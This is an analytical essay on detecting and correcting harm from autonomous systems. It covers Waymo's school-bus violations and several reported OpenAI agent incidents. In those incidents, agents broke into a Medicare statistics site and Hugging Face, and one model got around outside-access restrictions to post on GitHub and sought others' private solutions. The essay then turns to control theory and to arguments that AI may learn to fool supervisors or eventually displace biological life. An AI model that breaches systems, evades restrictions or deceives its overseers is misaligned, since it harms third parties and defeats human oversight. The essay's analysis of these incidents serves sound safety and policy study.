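| Method of choosing a plan | Lead over the basic agent | Expected share of comparisons won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General model with the eight criteria | 75 points | 61% |
| Small model trained on human choices | 120 points | 67% |

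Both leads were statistically significant. The trained model led the general one by 45 points, a modest advantage that corresponds to winning 56 per cent of comparisons. The gains were largest when the agent had only 15 steps.

These results show that people preferred the recoveries, but not whether the recoveries removed more of the harm. The judges were bystanders, and someone whose salary was in the spreadsheet might care less about speed and more about finding out who had read it. Li and colleagues assume that something else has already detected the harm, but detection is the hardest part of correcting an unpredicted side effect. They also warn that good recovery tools could weaken the incentive to prevent harm.

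The preference for quick fixes is a reason to treat undoing the harm and repairing the system as separate tasks. An agent trained on these choices may become good at deleting misplaced messages but do little to prevent more of them.

### Finding the cause and testing the repair

If a fault first appeared after an update, engineers can find its cause by repeatedly halving the list of changes. With 64 changes, they test a version with the first 32, then keep halving whichever half contains the fault, and find it in six tests. A fault that appears only sometimes takes longer to trace. If it appears in 20 per cent of runs, a version needs 14 clean runs before the chance of missing the fault falls below 5 per cent (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044), so six tests could take 84 runs.

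This method assumes that one change is responsible. It could have failed with the GPT-4o update, where the trouble seems to have come from a combination of changes.

An investigation can also cover too short a period. Fortune (2026) reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in outside researchers but set the terms of their review, which covered roughly the week of the breach. Investigators may be able to learn what the agents did from a week of records, but not how long the conditions that allowed it had existed.

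Agents can do some repairs themselves, as Codex did in the tests by Cao and colleagues, where it could use a game score or a task result to judge whether a repair had worked. For a side effect, someone first has to write a test that measures the harm. If the test is poor, the agent may only learn to pass it without reducing the harm.

Testers have to check that a repair has stopped the original harm and made nothing else worse. A car that now brakes hard at every dark patch of road may no longer splash pedestrians, but it may be hit from behind. Showing that the harm has become rarer can take a long time. By the earlier 3/p rule, a car that used to splash someone at one puddle in 1,000 must pass about 3,000 puddles without a splash to show that the rate has fallen. Since a repair can have unpredicted effects of its own, it makes sense to restore service in stages, as with a new release.

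### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Waymo after video from Atlanta showed one of its taxis going around a stopped school bus.

According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the Austin school district documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six more. In one Austin case, a Waymo taxi stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

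Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished installing a software fix on every affected vehicle by 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall on 10 December, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 3,067. Waymo's filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

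The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (an inquiry into whether a recall worked) covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The incidents that make up NHTSA's majority occurred over a long period after the fix, and the public version of its filing hides the total. Suppose the taxis illegally passed 40 buses in 100,000 encounters before the fix and 60 in 300,000 after it. Sixty per cent of the incidents would then have come after the fix, even though it had halved the rate. The taxis would still illegally pass one in every 5,000 buses they encountered, which is hard to accept when children are crossing the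 road.

Waymo's citation count is also incomplete evidence. A citation requires somebody to notice the violation and pursue it, and the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

Part of the cause may lie outside the driving software. According to HeadTopics, a Waymo taxi stopped behind a school bus in January 2026, then drove on after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that there were no children. A software update would not have corrected that mistake. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA will look for the causes of the later incidents in its query, and the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating separately.

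### The Medicare files

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent had earlier tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

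Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public.

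Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon, when its security team found it during a daily check of the inbox. The team began testing the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed a weakness in the website on the 15th. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

OpenAI said that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything. If that review is correct, there was little to undo.

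Both OpenAI and Services Australia had to learn of this breach, because OpenAI could restrict its agents but only Services Australia could repair the website. The website stayed open to the same kind of access for 12 weeks before the agency knew about the breach, and a malicious person could have exploited it in that time.

OpenAI could have told the agency four weeks earlier by writing as soon as it recorded the incident. Australia's own monitoring also failed to detect the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

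The late discovery also gave similar incidents time to happen. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, when the company had not yet examined the evidence from June in its logs. Even earlier, OpenAI agents had been active on a German wiki, whose moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June. Fortune reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI came to the site. Outside researchers inferred that OpenAI had discovered the activity and shut the agents down. If they are right, OpenAI corrected the problem without publicly disclosing it, so other organisations had no warning to check their own systems.

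OpenAI has since changed its position on disclosure. On 5 September, it said it was reworking how it reports such incidents, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that the company apologised to Australia later that month and promised a local task force. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, then told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company's response had not been good enough, according to ABC Color's *Australia alerta de una amenaza cibernética sin precedentes* (2026).

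### A model that OpenAI paused and brought back

OpenAI handled another problem more quickly, during limited internal use of a model that can work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes the episode.

In one task, the model competed to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model instead followed the competition's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and got around restrictions on outside access to do so. In another task, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. Earlier models had usually given up when they met such restrictions.

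OpenAI paused internal use of the model because of incidents like these. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that evaluates the session as a whole instead of each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

To test these safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again. OpenAI says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that everything they missed was of low severity. It then restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention since the model's return several weeks earlier.

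The sequence was sensible, but there is little evidence that the repair worked. OpenAI gave no figures for the replay, and it notes that the model may not repeat a failure, because its behaviour is partly random and the recreated settings were imperfect. Replaying old failures also gives little information about new ones.

The severity ratings are also open to question. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it had no effect only because it timed out. Someone rating the action by what it could have done would probably not call it low severity.

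OpenAI's statement that it has "not observed" any serious circumvention is also a weaker assurance than it sounds. On the day it published its post, the company hadn't discovered the Medicare breach, which was already a month old. That agent, however, was working in a training and evaluation environment, not in this deployment.

The GitHub post shows the limits of undoing harm. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other competitors had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited the model's method, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The leak helped other people's research in this case, but closing the post would have been just as ineffective if it had contained a customer's private data.

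### The delays compared

| Case | Start | When somebody learned or acted | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo, original fault | Taxis pass school buses, before October 2025 | NHTSA begins investigating, October 2025 | Unknown, because earlier violations may have gone unreported |
| Waymo, doubtful repair | Waymo completes the fix, 17 November 2025 | NHTSA opens its recall query, 6 November 2026 | 354 days |
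| Medicare, OpenAI | Agent opens the files, 19 June 2026 | OpenAI has recorded the incident, 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Medicare, website's owner | Agent opens the files, 19 June 2026 | Services Australia reads the email, 11 September | 84 days |
| Medicare, public | Agent opens the files, 19 June 2026 | The government announces the breach, 24 September | 97 days |
| OpenAI's paused model | Model posts on GitHub, spring 2026 | OpenAI closes the post | "Quickly", with no figure |

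The regulator took 354 days to formally challenge the repair, but Waymo and the schools knew of some later violations well before that. The delay was shortest in the deployment with few users and close monitoring. This supports limited releases, though three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

### Who can compel a correction

OpenAI chose to pause its model, and Waymo called its recall voluntary. If a company won't act, the power to make it act depends heavily on the kind of system.

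US law is strongest for vehicles. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days, inform owners and fix the defect free of charge. If it refuses, NHTSA can order a recall. The agency can also hold a hearing on whether a repair was adequate and order the manufacturer to do more.

Lawmakers designed recalls for owners who take their cars to a garage. Waymo runs its own fleet and had already updated every affected car when it filed the recall. The filing therefore served as a record of what Waymo claimed to have fixed and when, which NHTSA could check against later incidents. Waymo says it is open to further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to self-driving software that changes over time, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. A fleet may receive many updates in a year, which can make it hard to tell which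 one fixed the problem.

NHTSA's power is also limited to safety. It could act against a car whose spray blinds cyclists, but probably not against one whose spray only ruins people's coats.

The EU's AI Act contains broader duties, but many don't apply yet. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and Article 20 requires them to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules. Under Article 73, they must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or sooner if someone has died or critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. These duties apply only to systems classified as high-risk, so the postponement that delayed Article 14 delays them too.

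Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrections, without undue delay. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. However, the Act defines serious incidents by consequences such as death, serious damage to property and violations of fundamental rights, so a breach in which no patient records were read might not qualify. It is also unclear how far the duty covers a model that a company uses only internally.

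California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but the Act doesn't give it a general power to order a repair. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

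California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach, as OpenAI describes it, probably meets neither condition.

Even if it did, these laws would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so a 72-hour limit would have expired by 15 August and a 15-day limit by 27 August, two weeks before the company wrote to Services Australia. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach, because both start at discovery. The reports would also have gone to an American state, which might not have told Australia.

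Australia had no such rule. OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a legal duty to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November 2026, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the OpenAI breach. It plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would require companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. It also plans to set up a regulator that can impose significant penalties.

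The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents. Companies that report promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That protection could encourage companies to search their records as OpenAI did in August. Without it, a company could avoid triggering a reporting deadline by never looking for incidents.

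## How delay, noise and missing information limit any controller

Every controller, whether a company or a circuit, works with late, inaccurate and incomplete information, although stricter reporting laws can shorten a delay. Since the 1940s, engineers and mathematicians have proved limits on what any controller can achieve in those conditions. Each limit holds only under certain assumptions, which people often leave out when they quote it.

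### Too few responses

W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), published the law of requisite variety in 1956. The law relates the number of disturbances a controller faces to the number of responses it can make.

Suppose a gust can push a hovering drone to the right by any whole number of centimetres from 1 to 8, and the controller can either do nothing or push the drone 4 centimetres to the left. The best it can do is ignore the four weakest gusts and push back against the four strongest, which leaves the drone 1, 2, 3 or 4 centimetres off course. No rule for choosing between the two responses can reduce the number of possible final positions below four. Under either response, each gust leaves the drone in a different position, so at most two of the eight gusts can lead to the same one. Four suitable responses could reduce the number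 of final positions to two, and eight could reduce it to one.

In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes, provided that different disturbances under the same response always give different outcomes. If V is the logarithm to base 2 of each number, the law becomes

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K,

which for the drone is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. The last term, which Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* includes, is buffering, the variety that the system absorbs without any response. It is zero for the hovering drone. A heavy drone standing on the ground might not move in any of the eight gusts, so K would be 3 and it would need no controller at all.

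A popular version of the law leaves out K and requires at least as many responses as disturbances. Principia Cybernetica rejects this version with the example of a bacterium, which can only make random movements more or less often. Those two actions are usually enough for it to find food and escape poisons in a complicated environment.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a "limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss good options. Ashby presented the law as a fact about tables that no experiment could overturn, so calling it a tautology does little to weaken it. The warning is more useful, because the law counts outcomes without measuring how bad they are. If the drone can be 4 centimetres off course without harming anyone, two responses are enough.

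Nobody can count the disturbances behind an unpredicted side effect. Principia Cybernetica concludes that a system should have as many different responses as possible. This advice is doubtful because each new response can cause side effects of its own. A designer can often reduce the disturbances instead, for example by keeping the puddle car off wet roads.

### Whether a good controller needs a model

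Roger Conant and Ashby made a bolder claim in the title of a 1970 paper, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their set-up, the regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. A good regulator makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes their entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is 0 bits if one outcome is certain and 1 bit if two are equally likely.

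Suppose a regulator gets outcome A 60 per cent of the time and outcome B 20 per cent. In the remaining 20 per cent, the system is in a state where the regulator can produce either. If it picks at random, A occurs 70 per cent of the time overall and the entropy is 0.88 bits. If it always picks A, A occurs 80 per cent of the time and the entropy falls to 0.72 bits. The best regulator therefore never produces two different outcomes in the same state.

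A regulator might alternate between two responses that have the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard that as unnecessary complexity. A regulator that doesn't alternate has exactly one response to each state of the system, and they call this mapping from states to responses a model.

The good regulator theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof covers only good regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. The model, which is a mapping from the system's states to responses, can also contain no information about the system. If one response works in every state, the simplest good regulator always gives that response. "Good" here means that outcomes are predictable, so a good regulator can still cause harm, as with a car that soaks every pedestrian it passes.

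Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem that covers every good regulator. Their agent has an internal state, which determines its action and changes with each sensor reading. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret each internal state as a belief about the environment, and the theorem guarantees that these beliefs change consistently as readings arrive.

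A thermostat might switch a heater off at 23 degrees and on at 21. The room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools at the same rate with it off. The heater is on at 21 and 22 degrees as the room warms, and off at 23 and 22 as it cools, so an observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 21 or 22 degrees and "off" as the belief that it is at 22 or 23. When the reading reaches 23, the thermostat switches off, and the new belief attributed to it is still true.

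The observer supplies the interpretation, and it can be trivial. Even a doorstop counts as having a model under this theorem, but it has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model. A car permanently limited to 15 km/h beside pavements is similar, because it would splash few people without representing water. The new theorem covers systems that change in separate steps without randomness, and it is not obvious how to extend it to random ones.

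### What a measurement is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, calculated how much a controller can gain by measuring a system before it acts. They use entropy to describe uncertainty about the system's state. Let ΔH_open be the largest reduction in entropy that a controller can achieve without measuring, and ΔH_closed the reduction it achieves after measuring. Then

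ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C),

where I(X; C) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the controller C has learned about the state X.

In one example, a system is in state 0 or 1, and the controller can only leave it alone or flip it. If the states are equally likely, flipping blindly leaves them equally likely. A controller that first measures the state can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the measurement provides only 0.53 bits, and the system ends in the wrong state one time in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A reset button that always sets the state to 0 would remove the whole bit without any measurement.

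Under this limit, one bit of measurement can still improve the result by more than one bit. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Command A moves it from room 2 to room 1 and otherwise leaves it where it is. Command B moves it from rooms 3 and 4 to room 1, moves it from room 1 to room 3, and leaves it in room 2. Either command alone removes half a bit. A controller that knows whether the robot is in the first two rooms or the last two, which takes one bit, can use A in the first case and B in the second. The robot then always ends up in room 1, which removes both bits, 1.5 more than either command removes alone.

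One bit of measurement has improved the result by 1.5 bits. The bound still holds, but only if ΔH_open is the most that a blind command could remove from any starting distribution. That maximum is one bit here, because command A removes one bit if the robot is equally likely to be in room 1 or room 2. A measurement can therefore improve the result by more bits than it contains if it lets the controller choose a command that suits the situation.

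Noise in the action leaves uncertainty that no measurement beforehand can remove. If a random fault reverses the result one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain even with a perfect sensor. Touchette and Lloyd prove in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* that, with the best choice of action, the remaining uncertainty never exceeds the entropy of the noise.

*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes that the original bound covers a single action, though later work treats repeated actions. The bound also concerns uncertainty, not harm. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control and acknowledge that control requires more.

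### The fewest messages that can hold an unstable system

Measurements matter most when errors grow on their own. Consider an error X that changes at each step according to

Xₙ₊₁ = aXₙ + Zₙ − Uₙ,

where a is the growth factor, Z is a random disturbance and U is the correction. The controller can't see X. At each step it receives one of M possible messages about it.

In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) study an error that, if uncorrected, grows by a factor of a at each step. The controller receives one of M possible messages about the error per step. They prove that it can keep the error from growing without limit if and only if M is at least ⌊a⌋ + 1, where ⌊a⌋ is a rounded down. An error that grows by 50 per cent a step therefore needs two possible messages, such as "left" and "right", and an error that doubles needs three.

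The reason is simplest to see if the disturbance is never larger than B. Suppose the controller knows that the error is between −C and C. One message tells it which half contains the error, and it aims its correction at the middle of that half. The remaining uncertainty then grows by the factor a, and the disturbance adds up to B, so the new limit is

C′ = (a/2)C + B.

With a = 1.5, B = 1 and a starting limit of 20, the limit falls to 16, then 13, then 10.75, and approaches 4. If a is 2 or more, halving the uncertainty doesn't offset its growth.

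Real disturbances may have no maximum size. In that case, any fixed scale of messages eventually fails, because some disturbance will push the error far outside the range it covers. Kostina and colleagues solve this by having the sensor occasionally use its message to report whether the error is still within the expected limits. If it isn't, the controller searches larger and larger ranges until it finds the error again, then returns to normal operation.

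*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reviews the data-rate theorem. For a system with several errors that grow independently, the theorem requires at least the sum of log₂ a bits per step, where a is the factor by which each error grows per step. Growth factors of 1.5 and 3 require about 2.2 bits per step. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that a noisy channel has to carry a reliable stream of messages for each growing error. Finding the minimum rate is difficult in general when the designer does not know the growth factors exactly, according to *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014).

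Meeting these minimums prevents runaway growth but doesn't guarantee a small error. With a = 1.99 and two messages, the simple scheme only keeps the error within 200 times the largest disturbance. The minimums also don't apply to an error that shrinks by itself. The puddle car's splashing stays at a steady rate, so if the operator hears nothing, the harm continues but doesn't grow.

### How noise sets the best strength of correction

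Feedback copies measurement errors into the system, a drawback that the Lund University lecture *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020) lists alongside the risk of instability. Suppose wind shifts a car sideways each second by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and its camera measures the car's position with a random error of the same size. Each second the controller removes a share k of the error it measures. In the long run, the variance of the car's position is (1 + k²)/(k(2 − k)), which gives these results:

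| Share removed each second | Typical distance from the target |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.3 cm |
| 0.62 | 1.27 cm |
| 1 | 1.41 cm |
| 1.8 | 3.4 cm |

A stronger correction reduces how far the wind pushes the car, but it also makes the car follow the camera's errors more closely. If the random errors are independent and normally distributed, no controller that relies on these readings can keep the car's average error below 1.27 centimetres.

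But this minimum doesn't grow with time. Without correction, the typical distance after n seconds is √n centimetres, which is 60 centimetres after an hour. With the best correction, it is still 1.27 centimetres after a year, as long as the wind and the camera don't change.

### Correcting on late reports

Delay makes strong corrections dangerous even with perfect measurements. Suppose each step removes a share k of the error as it was d steps ago:

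eₙ₊₁ = eₙ − k·eₙ₋d.

The error dies away only if k is positive and less than 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)). At this upper limit, the error oscillates forever at constant amplitude. For an oscillation of frequency ω, the changes from one step to the next have an amplitude 2 sin(ω/2) times that of the oscillation itself, so k must equal 2 sin(ω/2) for the corrections to produce those changes. The corrections must also be in time with the changes, which requires ω = π/(2d + 1). Substituting this frequency into 2 sin(ω/2) gives the limit.

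| Delay in steps | k must be below | Length of one full swing at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 steps |
| 1 | 1 | 6 steps |
| 2 | 0.62 | 10 steps |
| 5 | 0.28 | 22 steps |
| 10 | 0.15 | 42 steps |

Suppose the right speed for passing puddles is 30 km/h and a company's cars do 34. Each week the company adjusts their speed to remove half of the reported error, which seems moderate, but the reports it uses are ten weeks old. The cars reach the right speed after two weeks, but the reports still show them doing 34, so the company keeps slowing them down. By week 12 they are doing 11 km/h. The reports then begin to show that the cars are too slow, so the company speeds them up, and by week 23 they are doing about 65.

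Under this rule, the company can remove at most 3.5 per cent of the reported error each week without overshooting. At that rate, it takes 38 weeks to remove 90 per cent of the original error. With up-to-date reports, the company could remove half the error each week and reach the same point in four weeks.

The formula applies to this simple rule, not to every controller. The company could correct the whole error once and wait 11 weeks for reports about the corrected cars. Or it could keep a list of its recent corrections and allow for those that the reports don't yet reflect. Both methods work much better than the simple rule, provided the company can predict the effects of its corrections.

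Delay does not always cause swings. The Medicare website needed a single repair, so the 12-week delay prolonged the danger but could not have led anyone to overcorrect.

### Bode's integral

In the 1940s Hendrik Bode, an American engineer who designed feedback amplifiers, showed that a feedback loop which reduces disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. Let S(ω) be the size of a disturbance of frequency ω with the loop running, divided by its size without the loop. A value of 0.1 means that the loop removes 90 per cent of the disturbance, and a value of 2 means that it doubles it. Then

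∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π·Σp,

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero up, and Σp is the sum of the rates at which the system's unstable motions grow. The formula assumes a linear loop whose effect fades quickly enough at high frequencies. For a stable system the right-hand side is zero, so every reduction, measured on this logarithmic scale, requires an equal amount of amplification elsewhere. For an unstable one, the amplification has to outweigh the reduction.

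The control engineer Gunter Stein lectured on this in *Respect the Unstable* (1989), using it to explain the difficulties of the X-29, an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings that was too unstable to fly without a computer. The hardware can respond only up to some frequency, so the amplification of disturbances has to occur below that frequency.

Suppose an aircraft has an unstable motion that grows at a rate of 6 per second, and its hardware works up to 40 radians a second. The integral of ln S is then 6π, or about 18.8. Spread evenly over the 40 radians a second, this gives ln S = 0.47, so the loop amplifies disturbances by a factor of at least 1.6 at some frequency, even if it suppresses none. If it must also reduce disturbances below 3 radians a second to a tenth of their size, the remaining frequencies have to compensate, which raises the minimum peak amplification to 2.0.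 An amplification of 2 at the frequency where the loop's gain is 1 corresponds to a phase margin of 29 degrees, while engineers commonly aim for 45. The X-29's designers had to obtain an exemption from the usual margin requirements.

Limited hardware strength is another danger. If a drone's tilt grows at three times its own size per second, and its motors can correct at most 30 degrees a second, the controller can't recover from a tilt of more than 10 degrees. Stein (2003) discusses both problems in the printed version of his lecture and warns that inadequate control of unstable systems has killed people.

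The same trade-off affects the company that adjusts its cars on ten-week-old reports. Suppose it removes 10 per cent of the reported error each week, which is within the limit for stability. If the right speed varies over a five-year cycle, the corrections reduce the error to about a quarter of what it would be at a fixed average speed. But if the right speed varies with the seasons, they roughly triple the error, because winter corrections reach the cars after the weather has changed. If the right speed varied by 2 km/h either way over the year, the errors would reach about 6 km/h.

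Under Bode's integral, a designer can still choose where the amplification goes, either putting it at frequencies where disturbances are small or, if the hardware is fast, spreading it thinly across many frequencies. The integral also applies only to feedback from the error. The company could use a weather forecast to slow the cars before the rainy season without having to amplify disturbances at other frequencies.

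### Holding a chaotic system steady

In a chaotic system, small differences grow until they swamp any forecast. A standard example is the logistic map,

xₙ₊₁ = r·xₙ(1 − xₙ),

which is a simple model of a population that changes from year to year. With r = 4, a small error doubles on average at each step. A measurement accurate to one part in a million therefore gives a useful forecast for about 20 steps, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten steps.

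Controlling the map is easier than forecasting it, because a controller can measure again before the error grows. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a method by Ott, Grebogi and Yorke in which the controller waits until the system happens to come near a target value, then makes small changes to r at every step to keep it there.

With r = 3.9, the logistic map has a value of x, about 0.7436, that repeats indefinitely if undisturbed. If x is 0.01 too high, it will be about 0.019 too low at the next step, and within a few more steps it will be varying over most of its range. Raising r to about 4.0 for that one step reduces the next error to less than 0.001, so the following correction can be about a tenth as large. By repeating these corrections, a controller can keep the system near the target indefinitely, even though nobody could predict where an uncontrolled copy would be after 50 steps.

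The controller needs little information to keep x near the target. Errors there grow by a factor of 1.9 per step, so to keep x within an interval 0.02 wide, the controller has to locate it to within 0.02/1.9, or about 0.0105. This takes log₂ 1.9, or about 0.93, bits per step. By the result for unstable systems, a one-bit message of "too high" or "too low" at each step would be enough if the disturbances were small.

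The measurements have to be recent. Over ten steps, an error grows by a factor of 1.9¹⁰, or about 600, so a sensor error of 0.0001 grows to about 0.06, which is too large for small corrections to fix. How far ahead a forecast stays useful therefore limits how much delay the controller can tolerate.

This method has a narrower aim than control in general, which is to hold the system at a value where it would stay if undisturbed. A large disturbance can knock the system away from that value until it happens to return. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* emphasises that for nonlinear systems, holding the state near a point is a fundamentally different problem from bringing it under control from anywhere. The controller also needs information about how the system responds near the target, which it could learn from past measurements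 only if that response doesn't change too quickly.

A system with many unstable motions requires more information to control, but a controller doesn't always have to hold every part of it steady. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies the theory to turbulent flow along a wall, a chaotic system with a huge number of variables. To reduce drag, the controller opposes the flow's motion at the wall. The eddies can remain unpredictable as long as the drag falls.

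## Whether complexity must defeat control in the long run

Unlike an eddy, drivers, companies and bacteria change their behavior when a controller opposes them. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2023 that such systems resist correction or respond to it unpredictably, and that deep neural networks are among them. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make the stronger claim that nobody could keep a fully self-sufficient AI safe in the long run, however intelligent or well-meaning the AI was.

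### Systems that adapt to their controllers

Steinhardt writes about complex adaptive systems, which have many parts that interact and adapt to one another and to their surroundings. The whole system can behave in ways that no part does alone, and each correction changes the conditions that the parts then adapt to.

A city that builds roads to reduce congestion attracts new drivers and can end up with worse traffic. A predator brought into a park to control an invasive species may also eat native ones. When a government caps emissions, some firms pollute less but others move abroad. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, people took more care as cases rose and less as cases fell. As a result, each infected person continued to pass the virus to about one other, and many policies had surprisingly little effect.

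Steinhardt argues that the usual tools of engineering don't solve the problem of controlling complex systems. Engineers divide a machine into modules so that a fault in one doesn't spread. The US government has separate branches for a similar reason, but over time they have adapted to each other and found ways around their limits. Engineers also add spare parts, but in a complex system the spares can stop a correction from working, as when drivers avoid a closed street by using the next one.

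One reader objected that most of these examples describe a single attempt at control. A city whose new road fills up can try something else. Stockholm has charged drivers to enter and leave its centre since 2007, and traffic across the boundary has stayed roughly a fifth lower than before. The reader also pointed out that the US government might have worked worse without its separate branches. Steinhardt claims only that complex systems are difficult to control, and he proposes safeguards, so these would be better objections to a claim that nobody can control such systems.

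He recommends training an AI under accurate supervisors from the start. If its first supervisors make many mistakes, it could learn to fool them and then gradually get better at deception as supervision improves, much as bacteria evolve resistance under low doses of an antibiotic. He would also build large systems from small ones that already work safely, teach them to stop pursuing a goal beyond a certain point, and avoid feedback loops in which an AI speeds up its own improvement. A variety of models could check one another, though competition between them might push the group towards worse behaviour. He also thinks people should consider not building some systems at all. The advice on supervision is sound but hard to follow, because nobody has supervisors who rarely miss errors.

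### Landry and Ellen's argument

Landry and Ellen call their theory substrate needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material that makes up a system. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, it concerns AI that forms a complete machine ecosystem and no longer needs people. Will Petillo, in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, sets out the argument in nine steps:

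1. No system can fully sense, model and influence its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself therefore has effects it can't foresee.
3. Some of these effects produce parts that grow more than the system intended.
4. Natural selection favours those parts over the ones that serve the original goals.
5. Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.
6. Parts that are best at meeting their own needs gradually replace the rest.
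7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The machines therefore eventually destroy all biological life, whatever goals they started with.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, since sensors are noisy and models leave things out. The changes in step 3 include random damage to code, new code that the system learns, hardware that differs slightly from its design, and old parts that the system connects in new ways. Most such changes are harmless or make a part work worse. But if a change happens to make the system build more of the changed part, that part spreads.

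Petillo compares this with cancer. The immune system suppresses most cells that start to grow out of control, but some escape and kill the body. He leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would do better than an immune system, because he aims only to show that the argument is plausible.

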